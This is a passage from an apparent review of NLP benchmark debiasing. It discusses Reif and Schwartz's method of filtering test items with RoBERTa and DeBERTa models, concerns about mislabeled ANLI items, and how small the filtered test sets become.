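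Phang and colleagues' objection to filters could also be raised here, because RoBERTa-base selected the items and RoBERTa-large is a close relative. Reif and Schwartz also tested DeBERTa-large, however, and its average losses were similar to RoBERTa-large's for all three methods. The problem of bad labels is harder to dismiss. The first method selects test items on which a model gives the official label a low probability, the same signal that Swayamdipta and colleagues used to find labelling errors. A model trained on all of ANLI gets only 14.8% of these items right, and some of its failures are probably due to wrong labels.

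If a large language model is not fine-tuned on the benchmark, only the test half of the method applies, because there is no biased training set to control. Reif and Schwartz did not test models in this setting. The test half keeps only 13% to 21% of the original items, or 1,300 to 2,100 from a test set of 10,000. A set this small makes it harder to tell good models apart, but people can check every label by hand.
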